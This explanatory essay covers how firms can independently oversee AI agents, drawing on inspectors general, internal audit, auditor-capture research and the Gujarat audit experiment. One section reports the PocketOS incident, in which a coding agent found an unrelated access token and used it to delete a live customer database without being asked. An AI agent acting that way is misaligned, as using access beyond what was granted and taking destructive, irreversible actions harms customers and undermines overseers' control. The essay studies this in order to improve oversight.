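# Independent internal oversight of AI agents in firms

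## Internal watchdogs and what AI agents change

An internal watchdog is a person or office inside an organisation whose job is to check the rest of the organisation's work and report what has gone wrong. US federal agencies have inspectors general, many universities and companies have ombuds offices, and large firms commonly have a chief compliance officer and an internal audit team. Firms now also give work to AI agents, and that work needs checking too. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, changing records or running code. An overseer is a member of staff whose job is to check AI agents and the people who run them. A firm's overseers, with their head, budget and written mandate, make up its oversight office. Such offices are new, so most knowledge about how to make them work comes from the older watchdog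 roles.

### Agents at work and the people around them

Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an article in IBM's magazine, gives the example of an employee who asks a human resources agent about parental leave. The agent may explain the policy, work out whether the employee is eligible, suggest a plan and then start the leave request. If it gets the policy wrong, the firm needs to know whether HR, IT, compliance or the owner of the process is responsible for the mistake, and many firms haven't settled that beforehand. The deploying manager is the one who puts an agent to work and gains from its output. Here that is probably the head of HR, whose department can handle more requests with the same staff. That gain is a good reason to have someone else assess the agent as well.

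People use the word "oversight" for two jobs. One is approving single actions, where the agent drafts a payment or a letter and a person says yes or no before it goes out. The other is checking the whole deployment, which means asking what the agents can reach, which actions need approval, how often the agents are wrong across thousands of cases, and whether approvers read what they approve. Aquino cites a Wharton School study in which people tended to accept AI output with little scrutiny even when it was wrong, and another study in which managers reviewed documents less carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced them. The oversight office therefore needs to check the approvers too. Independence, pay and protection from dismissal also matter most for this office, because its findings can embarrass a whole department.

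### Four older roles

The US Congress created the federal inspectors general through the Inspector General Act of 1978, amid heightened concern about fraud and mismanagement in government programmes. An inspector general is an official inside a public body who audits and investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. By 2016 there were 73 such offices, with more than 13,000 staff and a combined budget of $2.7 billion, according to Johnson and Newcomer's *Searching for Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement*. Inspectors general choose what to investigate and largely hire their own staff. The agency must give them the information they need, and they may publicly object to the budget it proposes for them. However, they cannot force the agency to act. The agency may reject a recommendation as long as it reports the outcome, and the Department of Justice decides whether to prosecute.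 Supporters credit the offices with $17 in savings and recovered funds for every dollar spent, but Johnson and Newcomer warn that this measure may overstate the difference they make.

An ombuds is an independent and impartial person who hears concerns in confidence and helps to resolve them informally. The idea reached the United States in the early 1960s and then developed separately in government, universities and business, so the title covers several jobs. The relevant one for firms is the organisational ombuds. MWI's *What Is an Organizational Ombuds?*, an extract from a 2022 handbook by Charles Howard, says organisations need one because some people are unwilling or afraid to take a problem to their manager, to human resources or to compliance. The ombuds explains the rules, helps people weigh their options, mediates if both sides agree, and tells senior leaders about patterns without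 naming anyone. An ombuds does not investigate or make policy, and telling the ombuds about a problem does not count as giving the organisation formal notice.

A chief compliance officer is the executive responsible for seeing that a firm follows the law and its own rules. Two measures did much to spread the role in the United States, though no single law created it. Federal sentencing guidelines that took effect in 1991 allow a lower fine for a convicted company that had an effective compliance programme with a senior person in charge, and since 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required registered investment advisers to appoint a chief compliance officer. The officer drafts rules, trains staff, monitors conduct and investigates breaches, but has limited power as part of management. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, notes that risk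 and compliance staff may recommend policies and standards, but management, and often the board, has to approve them. A compliance officer who thinks a product is too risky can usually object and escalate, but the decision to sell it normally stays with the business.

Internal audit exists because a board of directors cannot see for itself whether the controls that managers describe work. The profession's main association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), dates from 1941 (IIA, *The Case for Integrated Assurance*, 2026). Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines internal audit as a team that evaluates a company's risk management, controls and governance, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team may test any process and give advice, but under the IIA's current guidance, as summarised by Mims (2026) in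 *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, auditors take on no management responsibility and no decision-making power. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these are associations, and well-run firms may simply be the ones that pay for good auditors. He also warns that senior management can capture the audit team, so that it serves the people it should be checking.

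### The three lines, and a place for the overseer

Most listed companies, and financial firms especially, arrange these roles by a scheme that the IIA published in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense". The IIA has since dropped "Defense" from the title and revised the scheme twice, most recently on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026). The first line is the managers in the business who own a risk and run the processes and controls that deal with it. Risk and compliance staff form the second line and supply expertise, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit is the third, and gives the board an independent judgement of the other two. The Institute of Internal Auditors - Australia (2026) places business units and risk and compliance staff inside the line management structure and internal audit outside it, which is the boundary that matters most for independence.

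Marks doubts that the new version is much use. He argues that plenty of people supply "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", including the finance department, IT quality assurance and arguably production supervisors, so the definition no longer shows who belongs in the second line. His complaint has practical consequences for AI agents. An information security team that sets the agents' permissions is running a control. If the same team is then asked whether those permissions are too wide, it is reviewing its own work, whichever line the chart puts it in.

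Serine (2026) argues in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* that the model can survive if each line moves closer to the work. The business unit would specify exactly when an agent must stop and let a person decide. Compliance would set the thresholds that trigger a review and say what evidence the firm must keep. Auditors would trace real cases from input to action instead of reading committee minutes. Serine, who co-founded the company KLA Digital, offers no data showing that firms organised this way do better. Still, the division of labour is sensible, and the person who approves single actions would clearly belong in the business unit.

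The oversight office is harder to place. If it sits beside compliance, it can set rules for agents and take part in decisions about them, but it shares a management structure with the executives who want the agents to succeed. Putting it inside internal audit makes it more independent of those executives, but then it should not design the rules it will later test, and switching off an agent looks very much like the kind of management decision that auditors are not supposed to make. The IIA lets a head of internal audit take on second-line duties if safeguards protect the team's independence. A firm can also combine the two approaches by having the office work alongside compliance day to day and giving it direct access to the board.

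### What changes when the worker is an agent

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, had a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reports that the agent hit a mismatch in its login credentials, searched for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, a command that deleted the storage volume holding the live customer database in nine seconds. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

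On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, starting from a three-month-old backup. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway recovered the data on Sunday, half an hour after its chief executive contacted Crane. Crane wrote his account as an angry customer before the recovery, but Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command, the stray token and the immediate deletion. The case shows fairly well how checking an agent differs from checking a person, though one case cannot show how often such incidents happen.

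The most obvious difference is speed. Crane told Aquino that he was at his computer while the deletion ran, and that he learned of it from texts on his phone about systems going down. A human supervisor can't step in at that pace, so any safeguard has to be in place before the action starts. Railway has since added one. Deletions through the route the agent used now take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did for people using Railway's dashboard. Volume is also a problem. PocketOS lost its data to one command from one agent, so the damage was easy to notice, but small errors made all day by hundreds of agents may go unnoticed.

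The records are different too, because agents write part of them. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane presented this as a written confession. It deserves less weight than a confession, because a language model generates a plausible answer from the transcript and the wording of the question. The answer may well be accurate, and here it fits the command that Railway published, but it cannot replace a log that the agent did not help write. The same caution applies to the case notes and summaries that agents write in ordinary office work.

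Vendors pose another difficulty. Three outside companies had a part in what happened at PocketOS, and Crane could not inspect any of them. He had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. He and Railway still disagree about why it could. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that the set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to pick. For more than 30 hours Crane could not find out whether his data was recoverable, although Railway had held an offsite copy. Serine raises a slower version of the same difficulty, in which a vendor updates the model and somebody in the firm has to decide whether the process is still safe.

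Relying on a vendor does little to excuse a firm, at least in finance. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, issued guidelines on AI risk that take effect a year later. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they apply to all financial institutions and call for clear accountability. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists AI agents among the systems they cover. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for AI in their services even when a third party develops or operates it.

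Finally, an investigator cannot question an agent as they would a colleague. An investigator who looks into a human error interviews the person, compares their story with what others remember, and can expect some people to come forward because they are worried or ashamed. Abdelwahab notes that a person who runs a command knows why, and that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. An agent also has no job to lose and will not go to the ombuds. The people worth interviewing are the manager who deployed the agent, the engineers who gave it access, and the staff who deal with the complaints. At PocketOS, Crane held most of these roles, but a larger firm can separate them.

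### An insurer with 200 agents

A hypothetical insurer runs 200 claims-handling agents, all on a model from one outside vendor. Each agent reads a claim, asks the customer for documents, compares the loss with the policy, then pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to a human handler. The deploying manager is the claims director, whose pay depends on speed and cost. The board has just set up an oversight office with a head, a few staff and a mandate to check the agents.

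Suppose each of the 200 agents closes 40 claims a day, for a total of 8,000 decisions. A person who spends ten minutes on a file can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing every decision would take about 167 people, nearly one per agent, and would wipe out most of the saving. Human approval can cover the large or unusual claims. For the rest, the office has to rely on samples, complaint figures and tests. It has to choose these itself, because the claims department would pick samples that show what it wants the office to see.

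Different errors hurt different people. If the agents pay too much, the cost figures rise and the claims director has every reason to find out why. If they refuse valid claims, the files close quickly and cheaply, and the loss falls on customers, some of whom will never complain. The handlers who take over the difficult cases may notice a pattern of bad refusals, but they work for the claims director.

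The office cannot join the claims department because financial regulators require a clear separation between the business and the staff who monitor its risks, as Chartered IIA's *Explained* notes. Smaller firms in other sectors sometimes blend the two. The office therefore starts out beside compliance, under an executive who also has a budget to meet. It first asks for a list of every system and credential that the 200 agents can access. The claims director's staff have part of that list, and the vendor has the rest.

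## How overseers come to side with those they check

The insurer's overseers will spend much of their week with the claims department. They need its handlers to explain files, its engineers to pull logs and its director to attend meetings about errors. After a year or two they may start defending the department to outsiders. An overseer who serves the interests of the people they should be checking has been captured. Sometimes the overseer gets something in return for keeping quiet, but often they have come to see things as the department does and honestly report that all is well.

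### A bargain between overseer and manager

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986) models the trade using three parties. A principal owns the enterprise, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. "Agent" here is the economists' term for someone who acts for another person, not an AI agent. At the insurer, the principal is the board, the supervisor is the overseer, and the agent is the claims director.

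The principal sees how much the agent produces, but output depends on both effort and how favourable conditions were. In good conditions the agent can produce a respectable amount without trying hard, and the effort saved is a private gain. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of what conditions were like, and can hide that proof but can't forge it. If the proof shows that conditions were bad, the agent is happy for the principal to see it. If it shows that they were good, the agent wants it hidden and would offer the supervisor anything worth less than the private gain to report finding nothing. The principal can't tell a supervisor who honestly found nothing from one who accepted the agent's offer.

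Tirole's solution is for the principal to pay the supervisor at least as much for producing unwelcome evidence as the agent could offer for hiding it. This is expensive, partly because a supervisor whose pay depends on chance discoveries will want compensation for the risk. Tirole warns that if the principal does nothing, coalitions between supervisor and agent may considerably reduce both supervisory effort and the flow of information up the hierarchy.

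A simplified version fits an oversight office. An overseer who holds evidence against a manager reports it if

w + pL ≥ kG + R

Here w is the reward for reporting, p is the chance that someone later finds out about the silence, and L is what the overseer loses in that case. G is the manager's gain from silence, and k is the share of it that reaches the overseer as favours. These can be money, but a manager can also put in a good word at bonus time, hint at a job in the department or answer data requests promptly. R is the overseer's expected loss from retaliation, meaning harm done to someone at work because they reported a problem or did their oversight duty. It depends on how common retaliation is in the firm, which an overseer can usually only guess from what happened to colleagues.

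Suppose an overseer at the insurer discovers that the agents refuse valid water-damage claims whenever the customer's photographs are blurred. The figures here are invented. If nobody finds out, the claims director would keep $200,000 in bonuses and future pay, and a quarter of that value would reach the overseer, mostly through a better job later. Reporting brings no reward and has an expected cost of $45,000 from retaliation. If the overseer stays silent, there is a 0.2 chance that the silence is discovered and the overseer loses $100,000. Reporting is therefore worth $20,000 to the overseer, the expected loss it avoids. Silence is worth $95,000, made up of the $50,000 share and the $45,000 in avoided retaliation, so the overseer stays silent.

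The insurer can change three of these terms. Unannounced second checks could raise p to 0.5, limits on moving to the claims department could halve k to 0.125, and better job protection could cut R to $7,500.

| What the insurer changes | w + pL | kG + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $95,000 | Silence |
| Second checks and fewer favours | $50,000 | $70,000 | Silence |
| Second checks and less retaliation | $50,000 | $57,500 | Silence |
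| Fewer favours and less retaliation | $20,000 | $32,500 | Silence |
| All three | $50,000 | $32,500 | Report |

With these numbers, no two of the changes are enough, and a cash reward could be enough by itself only if it came to $75,000 for this one report. Other numbers would give different results, but a firm that fixes only one term may well see no change.

The arithmetic probably overstates deterrence, because it treats a 0.5 chance of losing $100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $50,000. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that honesty often brings an immediate loss of income and standing, while the penalty for going along is uncertain and comes later. People choosing between a sure loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to gamble, so an overseer might stay silent even when the left side is somewhat larger.

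Rewards and penalties are also harder to use than the formula suggests. In Tirole's model, the supervisor cannot forge evidence, so rewarding bad news produces only true bad news. But an overseer's findings in a firm rest partly on judgement, and two competent people may disagree about whether a refused claim was valid. A bonus for each finding would produce a lot of weak findings, which managers would soon learn to ignore. Punishing silence is also difficult, because the firm has to show that the overseer knew of a problem, and an overseer who buried a bad sample looks much like one who happened to draw a good one.

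An overseer can also make a deal not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to deals struck in advance, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. They conclude that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. At the insurer, an overseer with access to the logs can read them quickly. But phoning a hundred customers whose claims the agents refused takes days, and nobody would think it odd if the overseer never did it.

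### Capture without a bargain

An overseer can be captured without weighing up any of this. Moore and Tetlock's article is about the outside auditors who certify company accounts in the United States. The law requires them to be independent, yet the organisations they audit hire them, pay them and can fire them, a complaint already made in 1997 in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception. More often, they think, pressure builds up gradually and professionals slant their conclusions without noticing, a process they call "moral seduction".

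Moore and colleagues name three features of auditing that pressure auditors to side with clients. Managers choose the auditor, auditors often go on to take jobs with clients, and audit firms sell clients other services. All three have counterparts inside a company. A department head may have a say in who becomes an overseer, the overseer may hope to move into that department, and an overseer who helped to design an agent may later have to judge it. The evidence that these features distort audits is uneven. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, and several studies found that audits got worse the longer an auditor worked with a client. But Moore and colleagues concede that the evidence on hiring and firing is only indirect, and researchers disagree about whether consulting fees bias auditors.

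The psychology behind the theory has firmer support. People who want a particular conclusion look for evidence that supports it, and they examine contrary evidence more critically when they can't avoid it. An overseer who likes the claims team might ask for a second sample when the first looks bad, but accept a good one straight away. Each request for a second sample is defensible, but over a year these requests push the team's measured error rate below its true rate.

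Moore and colleagues also offer a hypothesis about how small concessions grew until the audit firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In the first year, an auditor allows an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor accepts it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, the two are working together to hide what they have done. This could happen faster with AI agents, because each new model version or wider permission calls for another decision, and a firm may make four of those in a few months.

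People who must justify themselves to a powerful person with known views tend to shift towards those views, often without realising it. People reason more self-critically when they answer to an audience they respect and whose views they can't easily guess. Andersen's internal Professional Standards Group was responsible for holding the firm's auditors to high standards, but senior people at the firm overruled its recommendations on Enron.

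Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether working for someone is enough to shift a professional's judgement. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases on which the accounting rules were unclear. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is not large, but these auditors never met a client and had no fee at stake. They also had good reason to be on their guard, because they had all recently come from Andersen and the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias".

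In the second experiment, advisers' private estimates favored the side they had advised, even though they were offered money for accuracy. The 112 participants were split into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their own side, the advisers estimated the company's value, knowing that only the experimenters would see their answers. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a panel of experts' valuation of $14 million. On average, sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

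Some of these advisers received a flat fee, some a share of their side's result and some the prospect of more business from the client. How they were paid made no detectable difference to their private estimates. This is only weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because each combination of role and pay had just nine or ten advisers, but those on a flat fee were clearly still biased. In a third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Those who never met the client seemed less biased, though the difference could be chance. Overall, 57% of the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and 25% were.

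One possible remedy is to have overseers reach their own view before they see the manager's. For example, an overseer could estimate the agents' error rate before reading the claims director's figure. Moore and Tetlock's article cites research in which people were more cautious about making a self-serving proposal of their own than about approving someone else's. The experiment with the auditors does not support this remedy, since it made no difference whether they worked out the right accounting before or after judging the company's version. Still, making the estimate first takes little effort and at least leaves a record of what the overseer thought before hearing anyone's arguments.

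If most capture is unconscious, looking for dishonest overseers will miss most of it. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011), in *Ethical Breakdowns*, argue that few leaders are crooked, and that employees more often break rules because their leaders don't notice and may even encourage it unknowingly. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on auditors in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove intent, but someone who sincerely believes a biased conclusion has no reason to write one. Asking overseers to declare their ties may not help much either. In a 2002 article that Martin summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that auditors who disclose a conflict of interest might become more biased, and that investors can't tell how much to discount what they say.

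### The Gujarat experiment

A large field experiment in India suggests that changing how overseers are appointed and paid can make a difference, though the findings above might suggest otherwise. Since 1996 highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and air emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, when doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

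Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for two years. They randomly chose about half of the 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The researchers also arranged unannounced back-checks, in which staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

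In the second year the researchers tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

The old system was about as bad as everyone involved had said. At plants still under it, auditors reported 93% of airborne particle readings as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. Back-checks at the same plants found 59% of readings over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of cases.

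Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules than at their other plants, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the whole improvement. The result also qualifies the suggestion by Bazerman and his co-authors that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved with a client. The same firms became much more truthful once the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone was checking their work.

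The plants in the reformed half responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other half (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread around their average). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 0.5% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.14, and with a cap on the top 1% it was 0.11. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had high readings on other occasions.

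The reductions came from the worst polluters because the regulator was most likely to act harshly against them. It cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it in more than 70% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit. Plants with small violations therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An overseer's accurate reports would probably have as little effect if the board never acted on them.

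In the inequality, back-checks raised p. Random assignment and central payment cut k, and random assignment also reduced R because a plant could no longer drop an auditor who told the truth. Pay for accuracy supplied something like w, without rewarding bad news as such. It also avoided having to prove intent, since an auditor whose readings were wrong earned less whatever the reason.

Duflo and colleagues tested the parts as one package, so the experiment cannot show which of them a firm should copy. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and as long as plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year,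 when that pay began, but this is a comparison over time, and something else may have changed too.

The auditors in the experiment were also outsiders who visited a plant three times a year, worked for another employer and measured things with instruments. An internal overseer of AI agents works in the same building as the managers, shares an employer with them and often has to judge matters that no instrument can measure. The experiment shows that changing how watchdogs are appointed, paid and checked can together change what they report. It is uncertain how well the same changes would work on a colleague, and the shared employer is a reason to expect a smaller effect.

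### Who appoints the overseer

A 2011 Italian reform gives some evidence on the effect of appointment alone. Mayors had chosen the auditors of their own towns' budgets, and the reform assigned auditors at random instead. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the new rule reached each town only when its current auditor's term expired, while the other parts of the reform took effect at once. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used the different dates to compare towns. Random assignment broke the connections between auditors and mayors, and the towns improved their surpluses and repaid more debt, chiefly by raising more tax. The effect was largest where the risk of capture had been highest. These results suggest that the auditors mayors chose had been less strict, although a healthier budget doesn't prove that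 the audit was more truthful.

A firm is unlikely to pick the head of its oversight office by lot, but it can keep the choice away from anyone whose results depend on the agents. At the insurer, that rules out the claims director, who should have no veto and no seat on the interview panel. It probably rules out the chief executive too, if the agents are the chief executive's project. The natural group to make the appointment is a committee of directors who don't work in the business. They can also be enthusiastic about the agents, but their bonuses don't rise when the agents close claims faster.

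A lottery is quite practical for the rest of the office. The head can draw lots each time to decide who checks claims and who checks underwriting, and move people on after a fixed period. The length of that period is a matter of judgement. Vannutelli found larger gains where auditors had more expertise, and suggests there may be a trade-off between how biased auditors are and how much they know. Duflo and colleagues think assignments of more than a year may be better where auditors need time to learn a client's books. Two or three years seems a sensible guess for complicated agents. But rotation won't do much by itself. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, which did little good while the plants chose the next auditor.

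Overseers may go easy on a department they hope to join. Someone who has spent three years studying how claims agents fail is an excellent candidate to run them, and both the overseer and the department know it. The insurer could bar overseers from joining a department for, say, two years after they last checked it. However, ambitious people may avoid a post that closes off the obvious promotion, and the claims department would lose recruits who understand its weak points. Senior posts within oversight and internal audit would make the bar easier to accept.

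### Salary, bonus and budget

An overseer's salary should come from central funds and not depend on how the agents perform. The insurer should not pay overseers bonuses for faster claims, lower costs or the number of agents in service. Tying a bonus to the firm's annual profit is also a mistake, though a milder one. The claims director may correct factual errors in an overseer's work but should not contribute to the overseer's performance rating.

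Higher pay alone is poor protection. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The advisers in the laboratory remained biased even when they were paid a flat fee. Flat pay is still worth having because it removes one motive for leniency, but it won't stop overseers from sympathising with colleagues who work nearby.

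If the firm pays overseers a bonus at all, accuracy is the best basis for it. A second reader could recheck some of the claim files that an overseer has passed, and the bonus could depend on how often the two agree. This works for questions with a findable answer, such as whether a refusal letter cited the right clause of the policy, but works badly for questions on which careful people differ, such as whether the agents should see customers' medical records. The second reader also has to be independent of the first. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results in Gujarat might fade over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors, and two overseers who share an office could begin to collude without ever discussing it.

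An executive who sets the oversight office's budget each year can use it like a bonus for the whole office, adding a post after a quiet year and removing one after a critical report, without ever mentioning the reason. A firm can let the head of oversight take the budget request straight to the board, with the executive's comments attached, much as inspectors general can object to their budgets. Setting the budget for several years at a time, and having it grow with the number of agents, gives the executive fewer chances to reward or punish the office.

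The departments should not fund the oversight office either. Some companies charge departments for the internal services they use, and under that system the claims director could buy fewer hours of oversight. Nor should the office earn its budget by helping departments build agents, because it would then depend on the goodwill of customers it has to check.

The prices in Gujarat suggest that when an audit costs less than the measurements it should contain, somebody is probably making up the measurements. A board can check an oversight budget for underfunding in the same way. If the insurer's oversight plan promises to review 200 claims a day but pays for one reader, who can manage 48, most of the files will go through unread, and the overseer who signs for them will share the claims department's interest in hiding this.

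### Company shares

Firms often give staff shares or options so that they care about the company's success. The Gujarat and Italian studies did not cover shareholdings, so the arguments for and against giving shares to overseers are theoretical. The usual argument in favour is that shareholders lose money when a hidden problem comes out, so they have a reason to raise it early. This holds only if the problem is likely enough to come out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest report delays a product and lowers the share price by 5%, while a later scandal would lower it by 15%. If the chance of a scandal is one in five, silence costs the shareholder 3% on average, which is less than the 5% lost by reporting. Reporting is better for the shareholder only when the chance is above one in three.

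How much stock an overseer holds matters more than whether they hold any. An overseer with $20,000 of shares in a large insurer loses $1,000 when the price falls by 5%, which is unlikely to sway anyone. At a young company that builds AI agents, an early employee might hold shares worth $2 million on paper. A 5% fall would cost that employee $100,000, more than the total of $95,000 that favours silence in the water-damage example. Shares that the employee has not yet earned outright add to the pressure to stay silent, because they usually lapse when the employee leaves, which makes dismissal more costly.

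A company that builds agents would therefore do better to pay its overseers in cash, and to have anyone who moves into the role from elsewhere in the firm sell their shares first if they can. This is expensive for a start-up, and it may lose candidates who want to benefit if the company's value rises. A start-up that cannot afford the cash can at least let overseers keep their shares no matter why they leave. At the insurer, a small holding through an ordinary staff share plan does little harm, but it is better not to give overseers options that pay out only if the share price rises.

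## To whom the overseer reports

An overseer's reporting line is the person or body that receives the overseer's findings and judges the overseer's work. A firm can give these two powers to different people or bodies. Whoever receives the findings can shorten them, delay them or pass on only the welcome parts. Whoever judges the work decides the overseer's pay and promotion, and so has much of the power to reward silence and punish speaking up. At the insurer, an executive with a budget to meet currently holds both powers.

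Suppose an overseer there checks 300 water-damage claims that the agents refused because of blurred photographs, and finds that 45 of the refusals, or 15%, were wrong. (These figures are also invented.) Who hears about those 45 customers first will considerably affect what the board eventually hears about them.

### What gets lost on the way up

Reporting to the claims director, who is the deploying manager, is the quickest way to fix the fault, because the director could have the agents ask for a better photograph within a day. But the director would have to reopen the old refusals at the department's expense, and so would most likely tell the board only that the team found and solved an image-quality problem. That report would leave out the 45 customers and everyone else whose refusals nobody sampled. An overseer should report every defect to the deploying manager and to someone else as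 well.

Having the overseer report to the technology chief is convenient because the technical staff already work in that department. The overseer could probably report faults in the claims process freely, since they are another department's problem. Findings about the agents' permissions or the choice of vendor would not be reported as freely, because the technology chief made those decisions. The department might also treat harm to customers as merely a software defect. If a patch cuts the error rate from 15% to 9%, the technical staff may close the ticket without anyone asking whether 9% is acceptable.

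A general counsel is the firm's chief lawyer, whose job is to defend it. Lawyers may restrict who sees the overseer's report, or advise against writing down the 15%, in case a customer's lawyer later demands the document. The chief executive then receives an estimate of legal exposure, which may be small if few of the refused customers are likely to sue. Burke, a law professor and compliance officer, gives the example of a compliance officer who wants to disclose a problem to the authorities while the general counsel would rather say nothing and wait for the matter to pass. If the officer works for the general counsel, the chief executive may never learn that they disagreed.

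There is also a reasonable case for letting the general counsel run compliance as well as legal. According to Burke, Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, wrote in 2010 that a strong general counsel with the chief executive's trust could manage both functions. Burke replies that few companies have such a person. *The Role and Place of Compliance Within Life Sciences* (Boozang and Glynn, 2018), a white paper funded by a pharmaceutical industry group, describes a related view, that lawyers and compliance staff should work together so that the chief executive and board hear one position. This is convenient for the chief executive and board, but it means that lawyers and compliance staff settle their disagreements before anyone who could judge them hears about them.

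The chief executive outranks every department and can order the claims director to reopen the files. But the board sees the overseer's figure only if the chief executive passes it on, and a chief executive who has promised investors that agents will cut costs has a reason to call the 15% a teething problem. Banks commonly accept this risk. Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer* cites a survey in which 81% of respondents said that the chief risk officer, the executive who manages a bank's risks, reported directly to the chief executive.

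If the overseer reports to a committee of non-executive directors, no executive filters the report, but the overseer still has to shorten it to fit twenty minutes on a crowded agenda. Three hundred files become one line on a slide, which leaves out detail that might have prompted a good question, such as which customers tend to send blurred photographs. Directors may not welcome the finding either, because they answer to shareholders, who also like lower costs.

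### Two lines at once

US inspectors general report to both the head of their agency and Congress. The Inspector General Act places each one under the general supervision of the agency head or the head's deputy, and no one else in the agency. With narrow exceptions, mostly for national security, the head cannot stop an audit or investigation. Twice a year the inspector general gives the head a report, which the head must send to Congress within 30 days. The head may attach comments but may not change the text. When an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days.

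An inspector general's findings go to the agency head and then to Congress, so the agency can respond and start repairs but cannot bury the findings. Congress has also limited the head's means of getting a gentler report. Inspectors general have been barred from taking cash bonuses since 2008, and in the larger agencies only the President can remove them. A company board is a weaker second recipient than Congress because it belongs to the organisation under review and shares the embarrassment.

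Internal auditors distinguish between administrative and functional reporting lines. The administrative line covers day-to-day supervision, such as approving leave and expenses, finding desks and applying the staff handbook. The functional line covers the work itself. Whoever holds it approves the audit plan and budget, receives the findings, and decides the head auditor's appointment, pay and appraisal. Typically, the head auditor reports administratively to the chief executive and functionally to the board's audit committee.

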